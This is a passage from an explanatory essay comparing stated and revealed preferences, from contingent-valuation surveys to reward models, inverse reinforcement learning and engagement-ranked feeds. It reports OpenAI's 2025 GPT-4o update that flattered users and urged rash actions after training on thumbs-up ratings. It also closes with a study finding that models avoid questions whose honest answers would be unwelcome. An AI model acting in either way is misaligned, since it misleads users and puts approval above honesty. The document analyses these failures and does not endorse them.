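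Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replied that the problem lay in particular surveys. He listed more than 30 studies in which independent groups gave significantly higher values for the larger good, 19 of them on goods with substantial passive-use value. He also re-examined the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's earlier claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up all of Ontario's lakes than to clean up the lakes in one small district. He read the values off Kahneman's own graph and found a difference of about 50%. He conceded, though, that the bird study should probably count against the method.

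The list refutes the claim that respondents always ignore scope, but passing the test shows only that people would pay more for a larger benefit. The increase could still be too small. Economic theory doesn't determine how large it should be, because someone who mainly wants a species to survive could reasonably care little about the exact number of birds saved.

People may also have good reasons for departing from the expected pattern. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, respondents valued two rises in the water level highly but valued a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers, much less. In Kentucky, people valued saving every horse farm less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all.

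### Paying for a good and being paid to lose it

Strictly, willingness to accept compensation is the right measure of a loss that has already happened, because the public had a clean Sound before the spill. Carson and colleagues asked about willingness to pay instead because respondents tend to find it implausible that they could sell a public resource. The panel also recommended willingness to pay, because it feared that people would exaggerate the compensation they needed.

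The lowest price people would accept for something can be far higher than the most they would pay for it, even when the good is trivial and the money is real. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which they gave some students a coffee mug and asked the lowest price at which they would sell it. The median was $7.12. Students without a mug would pay a median of $2.87 for one. A third group, who could choose between receiving a mug and receiving cash, preferred the mug until the cash reached a median of $3.12.

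Income can't explain this gap, because the sellers and the third group faced the same choice between a mug and money and differed only in whether they already had the mug. The experimenters attributed the gap to loss aversion, which means that people mind giving something up more than they enjoy getting it. Michael Hanemann, one of the researchers on the Alaskan survey, showed in 1991 that standard theory also allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute. That could explain the gap for Prince William Sound, but hardly the one for mugs. A third explanation is that people misunderstand the procedure, and sellers may ask for more than their true minimum out of habit. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that the gap for mugs disappeared after training people in the procedure and letting them practise.

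If people really value things more when they already have them, or if nothing can replace the Sound, the $2.8 billion estimate understates the loss. If the gap comes mostly from confusion, willingness to pay is the better guide.

### Should economists abandon the method?

The economist Jerry Hausman edited a volume of Exxon-sponsored research on contingent valuation in 1993. His 2012 article, *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, argued that two decades of work had failed to fix hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, or the gap between WTA and WTP. He thought that respondents often have no settled value for the good and invent an answer. If so, better wording can't help, because those respondents have no existing value to measure.

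People's answers often vary in sensible ways, which would be surprising if they simply made them up. Carson notes that willingness to pay usually rises with income and concern for the environment. In the Alaskan survey, people who expected a second spill to do more damage than the first said they would pay more to prevent it.

He and his colleagues also compared survey values with estimates from behaviour, such as those from house prices and travel costs, for goods that both methods can value. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, published in 1996, survey values averaged 0.89 of the behavioural ones, and the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on how they treated the sample. The evidence that people overstate what they would pay may still hold, because the behavioural figures may themselves be too high. Travel-cost estimates depend on assumptions such as the value of an hour's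 travel, whereas Murphy and colleagues compared survey answers with actual payments for the same good.

The correlation is also less impressive because the goods range from very cheap to very expensive, and even a crude method would get their order roughly right. More importantly, the comparison covers only goods that people use. Nobody can check a survey's estimate of passive-use value this way, and Hausman's objection is hardest to answer for those estimates.

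The panel, chaired by the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, accepted that hypothetical markets tend to overstate WTP but rejected the view that the answers contain no useful information. It concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", with courts weighing it against other evidence. It set demanding conditions, including interviews in person where possible, reminders of what else the money could buy, and cautious choices throughout. It would judge a survey unreliable if respondents paid too little attention to scope, and it put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. This position is reasonable, because the evidence supports using surveys to show that a loss is large, but not to put a precise figure on it.

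The panel also recommended a yes-or-no vote, which became the usual format. Its weakness is that some people say yes at almost any price. In a second survey by Desvousges and colleagues, about oil spills, 34% of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more. Some of the 34% may have wanted to please or to show support for the cause. Even a lower-bound calculation would count each of them at $1,000, adding $340 to the mean. If the highest price had been $250, the same people would have added $85, so the estimate can depend more on the researcher's choice of top price than on respondents' views about oil spills.

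## Teaching AI systems what people want, by feedback or by behaviour

Developers of AI systems also have to find out what people want, and they can either ask or watch. People state a preference when they write an instruction for a chatbot or click thumbs-up on its answer, and reveal one when they demonstrate a task, edit the chatbot's draft, click on a post or keep using a service. A "like" on social media is a borderline case, though researchers usually count it as behaviour.

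Chatbot training relies heavily on evidence that is partly stated and partly revealed. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The choice is real, but the rater usually didn't ask the question and won't have to act on the answer. A respondent in a choice experiment is in much the same position when picking a plan for the river without paying for it. The rater may prefer an answer that reads well to one that would work.

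### Turning comparisons into a score

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the logit formula from valuation surveys, written for two options. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will pick A. A gap of three points raises that to 95%. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices, as survey analysts do, but the reward model scores the full text of each answer instead of a short list of attributes.

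However, the scores have no unit. Raters pay nothing for either answer, so there is no cost coefficient to convert the scores into pounds, as there was in the river survey. The formula can give the same one-point gap whether careful raters see a slight advantage or careless raters often miss a large one.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, list a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others among the origins of learning from comparisons. In what became the standard method for chatbots, developers first train a language model on example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from where it started. With the best trade-off between score and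 penalty,

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / *β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often, and A scores one point more. If *β* is 1, A's share rises to 73%, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. If *β* is 0.25, it rises to 98%, and the answer that 27% of raters preferred almost disappears.

Comparisons remain central, though developers combine them with other evidence. Direct preference optimisation, which Yuan and colleagues describe as widely used, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals assess, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before a launch, the company also tests the new model with a small number of users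 and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

Training on what people prefer also gives a different result from training on what they do. People may want an assistant to be patient and thorough but write short, incomplete answers themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving more weight to popular answers made the models better at predicting votes but worse at predicting what people would write. Shuffling the weights at random hurt predictions of what people would write at least as much, so the loss came from weighting answers unequally rather than from the votes themselves.

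### Users who rewarded flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

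Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

This is the developer's own early account, and the developer had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Its trials normally track patterns of use as well, so users' behaviour may not have given any warning either. But the ratings have an obvious weakness, because a thumbs-up records only how an answer seems at the time. If the chatbot praises a user's rash plan, the user learns only later whether the advice was good.

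### Working back from behaviour to goals

Instead of using ratings, developers could have systems learn from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward, a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

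The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as an example. To write the reward by hand, a developer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With inverse reinforcement learning, the developer would instead estimate those weights from recordings of people driving.

Many rewards can fit the same driving. A reward of zero for everything fits any driving, because it makes every way of driving equally good. Samuelson's theory has the same problem, since several rules for scoring bread and milk can fit the same purchases. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among rewards. They preferred rewards under which the driver's action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most situations. These rules pick out one reward but can't show that it is the driver's.

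Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about the best behaviour would not be enough to determine what someone wants. They offer a solution for choosers who take better options more often but not always, much as in a logit model. Lapses are then useful evidence, because someone who often takes the second-best option probably thinks it is nearly as good as the best. But many of people's mistakes are systematic rather than random, such as planning badly or holding false beliefs.

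*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a goal and a "planner", which is what turns the goal into actions, mistakes included. Suppose someone walks to work through the park every day, although the street is quicker. They may love the park and always choose the route that suits them best, or they may hate it and always choose the route that suits them worst. Both accounts predict the same walk every morning, so watching the walk can't show which is true.

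In symbols, let *R* be the goal, *p* the planner and *p*(*R*) the resulting behaviour. Let −*p* be a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

The two reversals cancel, so no further observation, in this park or anywhere else, could distinguish the two accounts. Another possible planner produces the same walk whatever the goal is, so with that planner any goal fits.

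Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but doing so here would tend to favour wrong accounts of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. An account with a blank goal is among the simplest, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour. The two argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account has to be longer, because it must also specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for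 wine.

Assumptions about human error therefore have to come from outside the behavioural data. This extends the objection that an observer can't tell a taste for betting on change from the gambler's fallacy. People make such assumptions constantly, and nobody who saw the walker would conclude that they hated the park. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Asking the walker would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values and rationality.

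The result is a limit on what data alone can establish, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods work well on many clearly defined problems. Developers are unlikely to build a system that assumes people always do the opposite of what they want. Plausible assumptions are more likely to cause harm, such as the assumption that people want to see more of whatever they react to.

### What people react to and what they want to see

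Social media companies rely on that assumption when they rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed of each of 806 US users with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary) and more hostility to political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side.

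Users still liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed, so for political tweets the time people spent conflicted with their stated preferences.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, largely because it dropped tweets from the other political side, including attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell greatly, and users did not see more from their own side. The users had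 rated the tied tweets equally, so this improvement came from the researchers' view of what a good feed is.

The study shows that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want. It can't show whether people would keep coming back to a feed based on their stated wishes, because nobody used the third feed and about half of the tweets available for it came from the engagement algorithm.

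More recent evidence suggests that the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). Users mostly followed accounts whose posts expressed values like their own (average correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values well. Their replies fitted much less well, yet X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply in order to argue, so the algorithm may be treating objections to a post as a sign that users want more like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people.

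A feed may also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems help to form the preferences that developers then measure, and that asking people questions also helps to form them. If they are right, clicks on a feed are partly evidence about the feed itself. The size of the effect is uncertain. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' political polarisation over up to three months.

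### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with different prizes and odds. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them, with their earlier choices on screen. Afterwards they made 13 more similar choices. The AI's choices could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write a good prompt.

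The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, either a person's first 13 choices or that person's prompt, and asked it to predict the person's later choices.

| What the AI received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

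The gap between choices and prompts was statistically significant but small, at less than half a question in 13. Prompts still provided about two thirds of the improvement over knowing nothing. But two carefully selected earlier choices were enough to match the average prompt, and few people could write a useful prompt as quickly as they could make two choices. Results also varied from person to person, with choices working better for 46% of people, prompts for 28%, and the two tying for the rest.

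The AI-written prompts help to explain the gap. The AI had the same instructions as the people but wrote about six times as much and used terms such as "expected value" far more often. Because the AI worked from the choices, its 73% result shows that a written prompt can contain nearly all the information in those choices. Most people's prompts left out some of that information.

Choices had the greatest advantage for people who broke the standard theory of choice under risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the theory, dividing both probabilities by four should not change which option someone prefers. For people who showed no such reversals, prompts and choices gave about the same accuracy. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with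 prompts and 2.6 with choices, perhaps because complicated preferences are harder to put into words.

People were poor judges of whether their choices or their prompt would serve them better. Before making the second set of choices, each person decided which of the two to give an AI. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most picked the one they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. Letting users decide how to instruct an AI may therefore do little to improve its accuracy.

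The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT‑5.4, though the prompts it wrote were no better than people's own. When the models received both kinds of evidence and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT‑5.4 49%, so which kind of evidence prevails can depend on the model.

The test may favour choices, because Ellis and Huang measured success by how well the AI predicted more choices. If someone habitually misjudges small probabilities, an AI that copies the mistake scores better than one that follows the person's considered instructions, even if the person would be happier with the second AI's decision. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because people give too much weight to the present. Their experiment is strong evidence that people's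 choices are a better guide than prompts to what they will choose next, but not that choices are closer to what people want.

Researchers also compare what AI models say they prefer with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that small changes to a scenario often led models to choose against a principle they had stated. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objected that those scenarios were hypothetical, so its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.
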